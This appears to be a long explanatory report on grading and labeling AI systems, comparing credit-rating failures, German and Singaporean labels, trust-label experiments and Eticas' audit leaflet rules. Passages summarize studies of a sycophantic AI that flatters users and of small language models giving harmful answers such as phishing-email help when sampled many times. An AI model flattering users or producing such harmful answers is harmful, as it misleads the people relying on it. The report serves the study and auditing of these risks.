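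The agencies also blamed the severity of the downturn. *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010) says that Moody's believed in early 2007 that the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection against losses. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that S&P expressed regret but maintained that its downgrades reflected the downturn and did not cause it. The exceptional fall in house prices made some failures forgivable, but AAA securities are supposed to withstand exceptional conditions, which is why investors accept less interest on them.

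Moody's and S&P had also published warnings about the mortgage market. Moody's chief executive testified that it had done so since July 2003 and had adjusted its assumptions. These warnings show that the agencies saw the danger, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Senate investigators found both agencies had failed to heed their own internal warnings. An investor who looked only at the letter grade would not have known about any of these warnings.

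### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power over rating agencies. The SEC must examine each registered agency every year and publish a summary of the main findings on its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page. The law also required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, so fewer investors had to depend on letter grades. Later SEC rules required agencies to disclose more about their past performance and barred staff who sell ratings from helping to decide them.

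Issuers still pay for most ratings. The Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank agencies by accuracy, which would have given them a reason to compete on accuracy instead of leniency. Insurance Journal noted at the time that the ranking might never happen. Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign an agency to each new deal. The SEC did not adopt it, so issuers can still choose their raters.

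Charging investors would remove the issuer's influence but create other problems. Investors can use a public rating without paying for it, so an agency would have to keep its ratings private or find another source of income. Some investors also prefer generous ratings, which let them buy riskier bonds and still meet the rules on what they may hold.

Assigning rating agencies at random would stop issuers from shopping for favorable ratings while keeping the ratings public. It would not correct an assumption that every agency shares, such as that house prices will rise steadily, so agencies would also need to publish how a rating changes under worse conditions. The same measures could apply to AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors. The audit register that *Outsider Oversight* proposed would also make unfavorable grades harder to hide, if it listed audits that developers abandon.

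## Voluntary trust labels for AI products

Most AI developers can choose whether to have a grade at all, whereas bond issuers could choose their rating agency but had many buyers who needed a rating. Several organizations offer voluntary labels in the hope that buyers will prefer labeled products. The most detailed designs come from Germany. Singapore has planned labels for AI apps after introducing them for internet-connected devices. Experiments show that such labels often raise trust, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell good systems from bad ones.

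### How VDE turns answers into letters

VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, published VDE SPEC 90012, a specification for an AI trust label, in April 2022. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) describes the method, which covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has several criteria, and each criterion has one or more indicators, which are questions about the product or its maker. The possible answers, called observables, are graded from A (best) to G (worst).

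To combine the letters, an assessor converts them to scores from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the indicator scores to get a score for each criterion, then averages the criterion scores to get a score for the value. The assessor rounds at each step and converts the result back to a letter.

If a chatbot collects no data from people who don't use it, an assessor grading it for privacy can skip two questions about those people.

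| Criterion | What the assessor finds | Indicators | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | The company complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A (0) | A (0) |
| Protection of personal data | Codes replace names in the training data | D (3) | |
| | Nothing prevents people from extracting personal data from the model | G (6) | |
| | Strict access controls and penetration tests protect the live system | A (0) | D (3) |
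| Consent and information | Each user group gets its own privacy impact assessment | A (0) | |
| | Experts have checked the consent process for manipulation, and users must opt in | A (0) | A (0) |

The privacy score is (0 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1, so the chatbot gets a B. One of its six answers was the worst possible, but the grade barely reflects this because the scores were averaged twice. Eticas, which grades each area by its worst score, would have given this chatbot the lowest privacy grade.

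The specification has a safeguard against this. An indicator can be a "negative anchor", which means that a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. There are also positive anchors. For example, if the training data contains no personal data, the criterion on protecting such data automatically gets an A, which is reasonable because there is nothing to leak. But anchors apply only within a criterion, so a company that broke the GDPR and got an A on the other two privacy criteria would score (6 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2, a C for privacy.

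The fairness grade has a similar problem because it combines three very different criteria, which cover discrimination, working conditions in the supply chain, and environmental impact (including whether data centers run on renewable energy). A developer that did nothing about discrimination could still get a C for fairness by treating its suppliers' workers well and buying clean power, which few buyers would guess from the word "fairness".

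Like the EU's smartphone label, VDE SPEC 90012 does not combine its letters into an overall grade. The letters don't measure how dangerous the product is. The specification sets no minimum grades and applies the same scale whatever the risk, so a C for reliability could appear on a music recommender or a medical device. Buyers and governments can set their own minimums.

Many of the questions concern documents and procedures. Under reliability, an assessor checks whether the developer defined the conditions the system is meant for, justified its choice of performance measures and tested the system. None of the ten reliability questions sets a maximum error rate. A well-documented system that is often wrong could therefore get a higher grade than an accurate one with poor records. Good documentation makes a system easier to audit, but a buyer who sees an A for reliability will probably assume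 the product works well.

### Who the German schemes are for

VDE designed the specification for products that need an especially high level of trust. Buyers could use the grades to compare products, and developers could use them as targets. A supplier could also have a component graded, and the company that built it into a product could reuse the grades without checking it again. That saves money, but a component that is safe by itself may not be safe in a different product.

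VDE still offers the specification free of charge and names Bosch, SAP, BASF, Siemens and the testing company TÜV SÜD among those that helped develop it. Their involvement shows that industry was interested, but it does not commit them to putting the grades on their products.

In 2024 VDE published a joint specification with IEEE, an international engineering association, and Positive AI, a French group whose founders include L'Oréal and Orange. Each already had its own method for assessing AI, and they wanted a common one. That should help buyers understand labels without having to learn a different scale for every product.

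VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced a voluntary standard from MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, for systems below the high-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act. VDE developed it with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The standard is mainly for start-ups and small firms that want to show investors or customers that their product is sound. Public agencies could also use the results to compare bids.

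A company first analyzes what needs protection in its case, which determines the requirements that matter most. It then works through six quality dimensions on an online portal, and the final report shows how far the system meets the requirements. Starting from the use of the system corrects a weakness of VDE SPEC 90012, which applies the same scale to every product. However, a company can carry out the procedure by itself, and the result is then a structured self-assessment, which a buyer should give less weight than an audit. VDE separately lists a seal from AIQ, which evaluates AI systems independently.

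### A label for a model's energy use

Researchers at the Lamarr Institute in Dortmund have built a label that relies on measurements. The label borrows the format of the EU energy label to help people without technical training choose between models, according to the institute's *AI Labels*. It shows an overall letter above four colored icons with measured values. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues showed people prototype labels for two models that identify objects in images.

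| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Energy per image | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
| Time per image | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The model graded A makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images as the model graded C, but it gets the better grade because it is faster and uses much less energy. That may be the right ranking for someone sorting millions of holiday photos, but a factory checking for dangerous defects would probably prefer the C model. If the label prints the values under the letter, factory staff who read them can see that the A model is less accurate.

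Users can also change the weights behind the overall grade, so a buyer who cares most about accuracy can get a different letter. This helps with private decisions, but on a public label a seller could choose the weights that suit its product. Fischer and colleagues warn that flexible labels could be used to conceal trade-offs, for example to make a product look greener than it is.

The energy figures also depend on the test setup. Both prototypes name the hardware and software used, because the same model may need more energy on a different machine. The German standards body DIN has prepared a common test method, *Test methods for determining the energy efficiency of AI systems* (2026), also known as DIN SPEC 91535, which takes both software and hardware into account. A label like Lamarr's would need such a method before buyers could compare results from different laboratories.

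### Singapore's device labels and its plan for AI

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency introduced a labeling scheme for internet-connected devices in October 2020. The scheme is voluntary for most products, such as cameras and smart locks, but Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the first of its four levels. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognize the labels.

| Level | What it adds | Main evidence |
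|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protection, such as software updates and no shared default password | The manufacturer's declaration |
| 2 | Secure design and development | The manufacturer's declaration |
| 3 | Analysis of the software for weaknesses | Tests by an approved laboratory |
| 4 | Attempts to break into the device | Tests by an approved laboratory |

The higher levels partly describe how thoroughly someone examined the device, so they resemble assurance levels more than grades. A device whose manufacturer didn't pay for laboratory tests may be at Level 1 and still be as secure as one at Level 4. Shoppers who read the levels as quality ratings would miss this. But the label does show the depth of the examination, which the German letters don't.

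In July 2024 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, announced a plan for safety labels on generative AI apps. Developers would tell users what data an app relies on, how it performed in tests and what risks remain. Teo compared this to the information that comes with over-the-counter medicine. By the end of 2025 the government had run a pilot in which specialist firms tested companies' AI applications. It had also drafted a testing guide for apps built on language models, but had not introduced a consumer label. Developing the tests first makes sense, because a label can't be more reliable than the tests behind it.

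### Labels raise trust

The best-known experiment used a real label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a nonprofit foundation. A company that wants the label requests an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee then reviews the auditor's report. The label lasts three years, with two more audits during that time.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. Participants rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had earned the label.

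Average trust rose by 9.1 points, from 49.4 to 58.5, for the high-stakes uses and by 6.6 points for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. These small to medium effects may be somewhat inflated, because everyone saw the label between the two ratings and could guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing the label.

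de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided that problem in the first of their three experiments by showing the label to only some of the 128 participants. Most of them lived in Germany, and the researchers had recruited them through social media and direct messages. Across the three experiments, a simple certification label increased both trust and the intention to use AI. A label that listed the principles of trustworthy AI worked better than one that didn't. People who had seen a labeled system also trusted unlabeled ones less, which puts pressure on other companies to join, including good ones that can't afford an audit.

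By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported that trust seals generally made no difference to participants' trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the organization behind the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites similar disagreements in earlier research, and the idea that past a tipping point a label can't raise trust any further. The design of the seal and the reputation of its issuer probably explain some of the differences in findings.

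None of this shows that people's trust was justified. The systems in Scharowski and colleagues' survey were hypothetical, so people's trust couldn't be compared with how the systems performed. Some of the 12 people they interviewed separately worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 thought the category "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. In the survey, 81 percent preferred an AI with a label, but only 55 percent thought this label addressed their concerns.

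### Readers follow the color

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a three-level traffic-light label. The 100 participants, from Germany and Austria, looked at invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green label and others with none. Participants were told that the color showed how well a product met seven EU criteria for trustworthy AI, but not how the criteria were combined or how the thresholds were set.

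A computer had assigned the colors at random, so there were no thresholds behind them. Participants still trusted green products more than yellow ones, and yellow more than red. They were also more willing to use products with better colors and said they would pay more for them. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the colors.

Pfeuffer concludes that such labels communicate trustworthiness effectively and should be compulsory. The experiment supports the first claim if the labels are accurate. But it also shows that a wrong label could easily mislead people, since participants responded strongly to colors that contained no information about the products. If a careless auditor gave a dangerous system a green label, most readers would have no reason to doubt it.

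Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. In a voluntary scheme, a company with a yellow result therefore has little reason to display it, and a company with a red result has good reason to hide it. Shoppers would then see only green labels and unlabeled products, and many would assume the unlabeled products were average.

The 16 people Fischer and colleagues interviewed about the Lamarr label had more technical knowledge than most shoppers. Only one was a beginner, and 11 had trained models themselves. They liked how quickly they could compare two models, and made more than 50 comments about the label's usefulness for decisions. Still, some misread it. One took "robustness" to mean that the model rarely hallucinates, although the figure measured accuracy on corrupted images. Another couldn't tell how much accuracy and energy use each counted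 toward the overall grade. Several didn't notice that the icons were colored until they saw the second label.

The label also changed what they paid attention to. Hardly anyone had mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but after seeing the label, they ranked energy use and accuracy as the two most important properties. Whoever chooses a label's contents therefore influences what buyers care about, even before they compare products. The interviews can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers had designed the label and recruited people who were interested in it, five of whom were former colleagues.

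*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Participants who saw a warning about this trusted the system slightly less, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and found it a little less objective. But the warnings had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A poor audit grade might similarly make people uneasy about a chatbot without making them better at resisting its mistakes.

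The most encouraging study, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact assessment, and others from a short card that explained the system's purpose, risks, benefits and safeguards in plain language. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

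This is good evidence that a summary can help people reason about an AI system, but the card contained reasons they could use in an argument, which a letter or a seal does not. To find out whether a grade improves judgment, researchers would need to show people real systems of known quality, including a bad one mistakenly given a good grade, and check whether the grade brought people's trust closer to the systems' actual performance. Kim and Martin did something similar for restaurant scores by comparing people's guesses with real inspections.

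### Why a vaguer grade can attract more companies

A voluntary label can inform buyers only about the products whose makers take part. In *Coarse Grades* (2018), the economists Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen ask why so many certifiers measure quality precisely but publish only "pass" or a broad grade. They argue that an exact score discourages companies with middling products from applying. A broad grade groups them with better products, so more of them apply, and the public can learn more overall.

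For example, suppose the quality of AI products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score. Buyers can't see quality directly, so they pay €1 for each point they expect a product to have. An audit costs €40 per product sold.

If the auditor publishes exact scores, a product that scores 80 sells for €80, which leaves €40 after the €40 audit fee. Without a label, it would sell for €40, because the unlabeled products range from 0 to 80 and average 40. So only companies with products above 80 gain from an audit.

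Now suppose the auditor publishes only whether a product scored at least 50. Products that pass have an average score of 75, so each sells for €75 and leaves the company €35 after the audit fee. Unlabeled products average 25 and sell for €25, so every company that can pass has a reason to apply.

| | Exact score | Pass mark of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of products with a label | 20% | 50% |
| Expected quality without a label | 40 | 25 |
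| Average error in buyers' estimates | 16 points | 12.5 points |

With the pass mark, buyers know less about the best products but more about the rest. Their estimates are more accurate on average.

When audits are cheaper, more detailed grades can work better than a single pass mark. If the audit cost only €20 and the auditor gave exact scores, every product above 40 would get one, and the average error would be 4 points, compared with 12.5 under a pass mark of 50. The auditor could reduce the error to 2 points by keeping exact scores above 40 and adding one broad grade for products between 20 and 40, whose makers would then find it just worthwhile to apply. A scheme that begins with a simple pass could therefore add levels later if audits become cheaper.

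The argument depends on buyers treating a missing label as a bad sign, but Pfeuffer's participants treated unlabeled products as average. If buyers in the example always valued an unlabeled product at €50, no company would apply for the pass mark of 50, because passing would leave it only €35. The auditor would have to raise the mark to 80 before an audit paid for itself. Twice as many companies would still take part as under exact scores, which would attract only products above 90. A broad grade could therefore still increase participation, but by far less than if buyers distrusted unlabeled products.

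The example also treats quality as a single number, but an AI product can be reliable and still leak personal data. VDE's method would give such a product an A for reliability and perhaps an F for privacy, and its maker might prefer to publish nothing. Combining the two into one passing grade would persuade the company to take part, but it would hide the F. That may be acceptable for minor faults, but for severe ones an auditor could require a minimum grade in each area and accept that some companies will decline to take part.

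### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier measures quality correctly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, examines what happens when a certifier barely checks. Edelman studied TRUSTe, which charged websites for a seal about their privacy practices. He compared websites that had the seal with other popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested sites for problems such as spyware and spam.

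About 5.4 percent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise simply because sites that sell things online were both riskier and more likely to want a seal.

This probably happened because a seal was worth most to the sites with the most to hide. A well-known retailer already had its customers' trust and gained little from paying for more. An unknown site that installed spyware could gain a lot, and the requirements were too weak to keep it out. Economists call this adverse selection. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, by contrast, bad companies stay away because they know they would fail.

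Nearly 95 percent of the sites with the seal were not flagged as untrustworthy, so the seal was only a weak warning sign. SiteAdvisor also tested for a wider range of problems than the privacy practices TRUSTe certified, and a site could in principle send a lot of spam while following its own privacy policy. But few visitors who saw the word "trust" on a seal would have made that distinction.

Edelman found that a competing seal, BBBOnline, had stricter requirements and that companies with it were somewhat more likely to be trustworthy. A seal's reliability therefore depended on whether an untrustworthy company could get one, not simply on whether companies paid for certification. For AI labels, this favors schemes that have someone other than the developer do the testing, such as the top two levels of Singapore's device labels, over those that accept the developer's own answers.

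Labelers also have to keep checking products after awarding a label. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised annual review of sites carrying its seal in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors to those sites had seen the same seal whether or not the review had taken place. An AI product can change far more in a year than a privacy policy, so a skipped review would matter more.

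## An A-to-E leaflet computed from an AI audit

Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026) uses fixed rules to turn the findings of a finished audit report into letters from A (best) to E (worst), whereas VDE's trust label grades answers to a list of questions about a product and its maker. The current version of the leaflet, from May 2026, is a working draft, and Eticas' published samples use invented data.

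Eticas sells audits, and OECD's *Gemma Galdon-Clavell*, a profile of the firm's founder, calls the Algorithmic Audit its flagship product. A well-known label would bring the firm business, and a client who pays for an audit will want good grades, just as banks wanted AAA ratings. Fixed rules offer some protection because they give the auditor less room to round a grade up.

### From a medicine leaflet to letters

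The leaflet comes from two proposals that Galdon Clavell wrote for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing*, the Spanish regulator initiated the project, and the proposals do not necessarily reflect the board's position.

Galdon Clavell (2024), in *Proposal for AI leaflets*, modeled the AI leaflet on the information sheet in a medicine package. The leaflet would list an AI system's purpose, the uses it was not designed for, its training data and error rates, how it treats different groups, and how people can appeal its decisions. It was meant for readers with technical knowledge and had no letter grades.

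The letters came from a companion proposal for ordinary users, *Proposal for Algo-scores* (Galdon Clavell, 2024). Galdon Clavell considered copying Nutri-Score, an A-to-E food label that subtracts points for ingredients such as fiber from points for ingredients such as sugar, but rejected this method because good practices could "compensate" for bad ones. AI has no agreed unit like the kilowatt-hour, so the proposed letters would have depended on which tests and documents a developer had completed. Developers could also have earned up to three plus signs, which the EU had dropped from its energy labels in 2021.

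The 2026 leaflet combines the two ideas and relies more on test results. However, its samples do not list excluded uses or ways to appeal, which someone rejected by a hiring system might find more useful than a letter grade.

### How a check gets its score

The leaflet gives a letter and a short summary for each of five dimensions: fairness, reliability, privacy and confidentiality, security and misuse, and governance. It gives no overall grade. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a similar choice in a note for the European Commission's research ethics team. Under that method, researchers rate the risk to each fundamental right separately and do not average across rights.

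Auditors score every check from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most severe. They can arrive at the score in three ways.

| Type of score | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric-based | Computes a result from tests | The share of answers that are factually accurate |
| Evidence-based | Verifies facts that can be counted | The share of required documents that exist |
| Judgment-based | Assesses quality or suitability | Whether the plan for handling incidents is adequate |

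All three types count equally in the grade, so a 4 that rests on one auditor's opinion has the same effect as a 4 from thousands of tests. Eticas hopes to gradually replace judgments with countable evidence, and countable evidence with automated measurements.

A metric's severity depends on how far the result is from a threshold and on the metric's margin, which is the smallest difference that matters in practice. If the threshold for accuracy were 90 percent and the margin 2 points, the severity would be 0 or 1 above 92 percent, 2 or 3 between 88 and 92 percent, and 4 or 5 below 88 percent. A system with 89 percent accuracy would miss the threshold but could still get a severity of 2, which is low enough for an A.

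The thresholds also depend on use: they are stricter for medical, legal, hiring and financial systems and for services for children, and auditors can relax them for internal tools if they justify it. This improves on VDE's single scale for every product, but it means a B for a hiring system differs from a B for an internal tool, so Eticas requires the leaflet to show which category applies. Eticas has not yet published the stricter thresholds.

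### The rules in order

Within each dimension, Eticas combines peak severity, which is the highest score on any check, with breadth of concern, which is the number of checks that reach a worrying level. The auditor goes through the following rules in order, and the first one that fits decides the grade.

| Rule | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Any score of 5, and at least half the checks at 3 or more | E | Systemic failure |
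| Any score of 5, or at least half the checks at 4 or more | D | Critical issues |
| Any score of 4, or at least half the checks at 3 or more | C | Moderate issues |
| No score above 2, and fewer than half the checks at 2 or more | A | No significant issues |
| Anything else | B | Minor issues |

Systems X and Y have the same average score but get different grades. System X scored 1 on all ten checks, so it gets an A. System Y has one severe failure, a score of 5, but its other nine checks scored below 3, so it doesn't meet the rule for an E and gets a D.

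| Scores on ten checks | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| X: ten 1s | 1.0 | A |
| Y: one 5, five 1s, four 0s | 1.0 | D |
| Y after its 5 improves to a 4 | 0.9 | C |
| Four 5s, six 0s | 2.0 | D |
| Ten 5s | 5.0 | E |

Under the leaflet's rules, unlike the worst-score rule in Eticas' risk taxonomy, Y gets a different grade from a system that fails everything, and its grade improves if the developer makes the severe fault less severe. A system with one 5 still gets the same D as a system with four.

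Adding checks that a system easily passes can't hide a score of 5, but it can make the system's failures look less widespread. A system that scores 5, 3, 3 and 1 gets an E because it scores 3 or more on three of its four checks. If the auditor adds three checks on which it scores 0, that share falls to three in seven and the grade rises to a D. Eticas would need to set the list of checks before the audit to prevent this.

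### Why Eticas rejected an average

A reviewer of the draft suggested a weighted mean, and Eticas considered using one to measure breadth. Eticas kept the counts because a mean could allow good results elsewhere to dilute a severe finding. The draft illustrates this with two sets of scores, but some of the arithmetic is wrong.

| Scores | Mean in the draft | Correct mean | At 3 or more in the draft | Correct count | Grade |
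|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | D |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | E |

The mistakes don't change either grade. Two checks out of four would already be half, which is enough for an E when one of them is a 5.

The corrected figures still support the case against grading by an average alone, since a system with four 2s has the same mean of 2.0 as one with 5, 1, 1 and 1 but would get a B under the leaflet's rules instead of a D. The peak severity rule is responsible for the D. It gives any system with a 5 a D or an E however Eticas measures breadth, so Eticas could use a mean for breadth without losing this protection. The better reason to keep the counts is that a mean would include the severe finding a second time, and "at least half the checks" is easier to explain. Eticas plans to reconsider if real audits produce grades that don't match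 the auditors' reading of the evidence.

For automated decision systems, such as software that scores loan applications, Eticas averages the grades auditors give at three stages, covering the training data, the evaluation of the model, and its results in production. Auditors round the average toward the worse letter. If any stage gets a D or an E, the overall grade can't be better than a C.

In a sample leaflet from Eticas, the fairness grades for the three stages are B, C and D, which average to a C. The summary reports significant disparities between groups in production. Those are the results that affect people, so a D would be more informative. The method could also turn an A, an A and an E into (1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 = 2.3, which rounds to a C. A "systemic failure" in production would then appear as "moderate issues" overall. A careful reader could notice this because the leaflet prints the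 stage grades next to the overall letter, but it would be simpler to cap the overall grade at the production grade.

### Counting the worst run

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so a single test may miss a problem. Under the May draft, auditors therefore repeat such tests and record the severity of the worst run. Eticas describes this as intentionally conservative, because a recurring failure still counts even if one run goes well.

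The result then depends on how many runs the auditor does. If each run has an independent 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the failure | Likely grade if the failure scores 5 and every other check scores 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | A |
| 100 | 63% | D |
| 300 | 95% | D |

Every row describes the same system, but a developer who pays for 10 runs has a 90 percent chance of an A, while one who pays for 300 will almost certainly get a D. The rule was meant to make grades more cautious, but it rewards developers for testing less. A buyer comparing the two leaflets would prefer the product that auditors tested less.

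Real models have many such rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no special tricks to get around the models' safety training. They counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer, first with one answer per request and then with 10,000.

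| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues also found that the ranking of models could change as each request was answered more times. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to slightly fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 answers per request. If an auditor scored any harmful answer as a 5, all five models would get a D or an E after 10,000 tries, even though Olmo-3-7B did far better than Llama-3.2-1B.

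Even 10,000 tries is small compared with real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers has a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in 300 runs, but it would occur about ten times in a million answers.

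Eticas also needs to define what a run is. For some checks, it could be a whole set of questions from which the auditor calculates an accuracy rate. If each answer has a 6 percent chance of being wrong, the worst of ten runs will be about 88 percent accurate on average with 50 questions per run, but about 93.5 percent with 5,000. This is because chance matters less in a longer test. Longer runs can therefore raise the grade, even though more runs lower it.

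### Minimum runs and test coverage

Eticas has partly anticipated these problems. It plans to set a minimum number of runs for each type of metric, and auditors must record in the audit report how many they carried out. Leaflets for language models must also describe test coverage, including the number of prompts, the size of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and how saturated they are. Eticas notes that 94 percent accuracy on 50 prompts is weaker evidence than the same result on 5,000. Eticas's March version had the same grading rules but none of these requirements.

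A minimum number of runs would stop developers from getting an A with only a handful, and it would make grades more comparable if most audits stayed close to it. But nobody would have a reason to pay for more than the minimum, since extra runs can only leave a check's severity unchanged or make it worse.

Showing the coverage helps readers who know how to use it, but many won't realize that an A based on 10 runs may be weaker evidence of safety than a B based on 300. Diners in California misjudged hygiene scores even with an explanation of the ranges, and the number of runs is harder to interpret than a hygiene score.

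Eticas generated a sample leaflet from invented data for Wiselook, a system that assesses job candidates. The leaflet does not yet have a separate section for coverage. Its summaries mention 10 identical runs in a reliability test and 40 attempts to manipulate the system through candidates' answers. One privacy test used only "a small sample". None of the 40 attempts changed a candidate's score, and security got a B. With only 40 attempts, however, the true success rate could be as high as 7 percent (at 95 percent confidence), so if a thousand applicants tried the same thing, up to about 70 might succeed.

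A better approach would be to base the grade on the highest failure rate consistent with the results. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on that rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), roughly 3 ÷ n for large n. Ten runs without a failure rule out only rates above 26 percent, while 300 rule out rates above 1 percent. A developer with a safe system could then earn a better grade by paying for more tests.

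Eticas already uses failure rates in its work with clients. *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026) reports that Galdon Clavell told Armilla, an insurer that partners with Eticas, in an interview that Eticas had suggested a limit of 2 percent on unidentified harm or drift for language models in education. An auditor would need 149 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a chatbot met this limit. A chatbot that failed in 1 percent of runs would meet it but could still get a D under the worst-run rule. For mild harms, the limit seems more sensible than that rule. But a single example of a failure that could kill many people should be enough to rule out a good grade, so the leaflet should keep its peak severity rule for those cases.

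Measuring very low rates of harmful answers directly takes a very large number of answers, but Angell and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from that version and weight each one by how likely the original model is to give it, compared with the unsafe version. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimated rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of that size from about 500 answers, but the auditor needs access to the model's internals, which shallow audits rarely include.

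Jones and colleagues instead estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is too imprecise to separate a B from a C, but an auditor could use such a forecast to see when a model that gave no harmful answers in testing will probably give some in wider use. The forecasts also assume that people's prompts will resemble those in the test.

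### What the auditor never tested

More runs don't help if the auditor tests the wrong property. Eticas gives the example of its own December 2025 audit of Career Scoops, a chatbot that advises schoolchildren on careers. The auditors compared the tone of its answers across gender, age and location and found no significant differences. They noticed that the chatbot implied certain traits were essential for particular careers, but they did not compare which careers it recommended to different groups.

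The chatbot could therefore have used equally warm language to encourage a girl to become a nurse and a boy with the same interests to become an engineer. A comparison of tone would not reveal this. Eticas now proposes giving the chatbot student profiles that are identical except for gender or race, then comparing the careers and the range of options it suggests.

The draft doesn't assign Career Scoops a letter, and the scores in this example are invented. If the three comparisons of tone each scored 0 and the language about essential traits scored 2, fairness would get an A. If a later comparison of recommendations scored 5, the grade would fall to a D, even though the chatbot would be no more unfair than before.

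The same problem appears in the sample leaflets. In the one for language models, Eticas gives privacy a B but writes in the summary, "Memorization risk not formally tested." A model that has memorized personal details from its training data can repeat them. In the leaflet for automated decision systems, security also gets a B, although nobody has yet tested how the system responds to deliberate attacks. A parent or an employer who looked only at the letters would assume the auditor had checked both risks.

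The rules apply only to checks the auditor carried out, so a developer who suspects a problem has a reason to keep the test for it out of the audit. The short summaries help because both samples state the gap in plain language. A diagram by Eticas shows that the detailed findings and evidence stay in the audit report, so readers of the leaflet can't easily look for other omissions.

Eticas could require a core list of tests for each type of system and withhold an A or a B until the auditor had completed them. The sample for automated decision systems comes close to this by defining a C as "Moderate issues or limited scope", though the May draft defines it only as moderate issues. But a reader who sees the sample's C can't tell whether the auditor found problems or didn't look for them. The sample already prints a dash for any stage that nobody assessed. Similarly, listing the skipped core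 tests beside the letter would show the gap without treating it as a fault.

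## Safety grades from a chatbot benchmark

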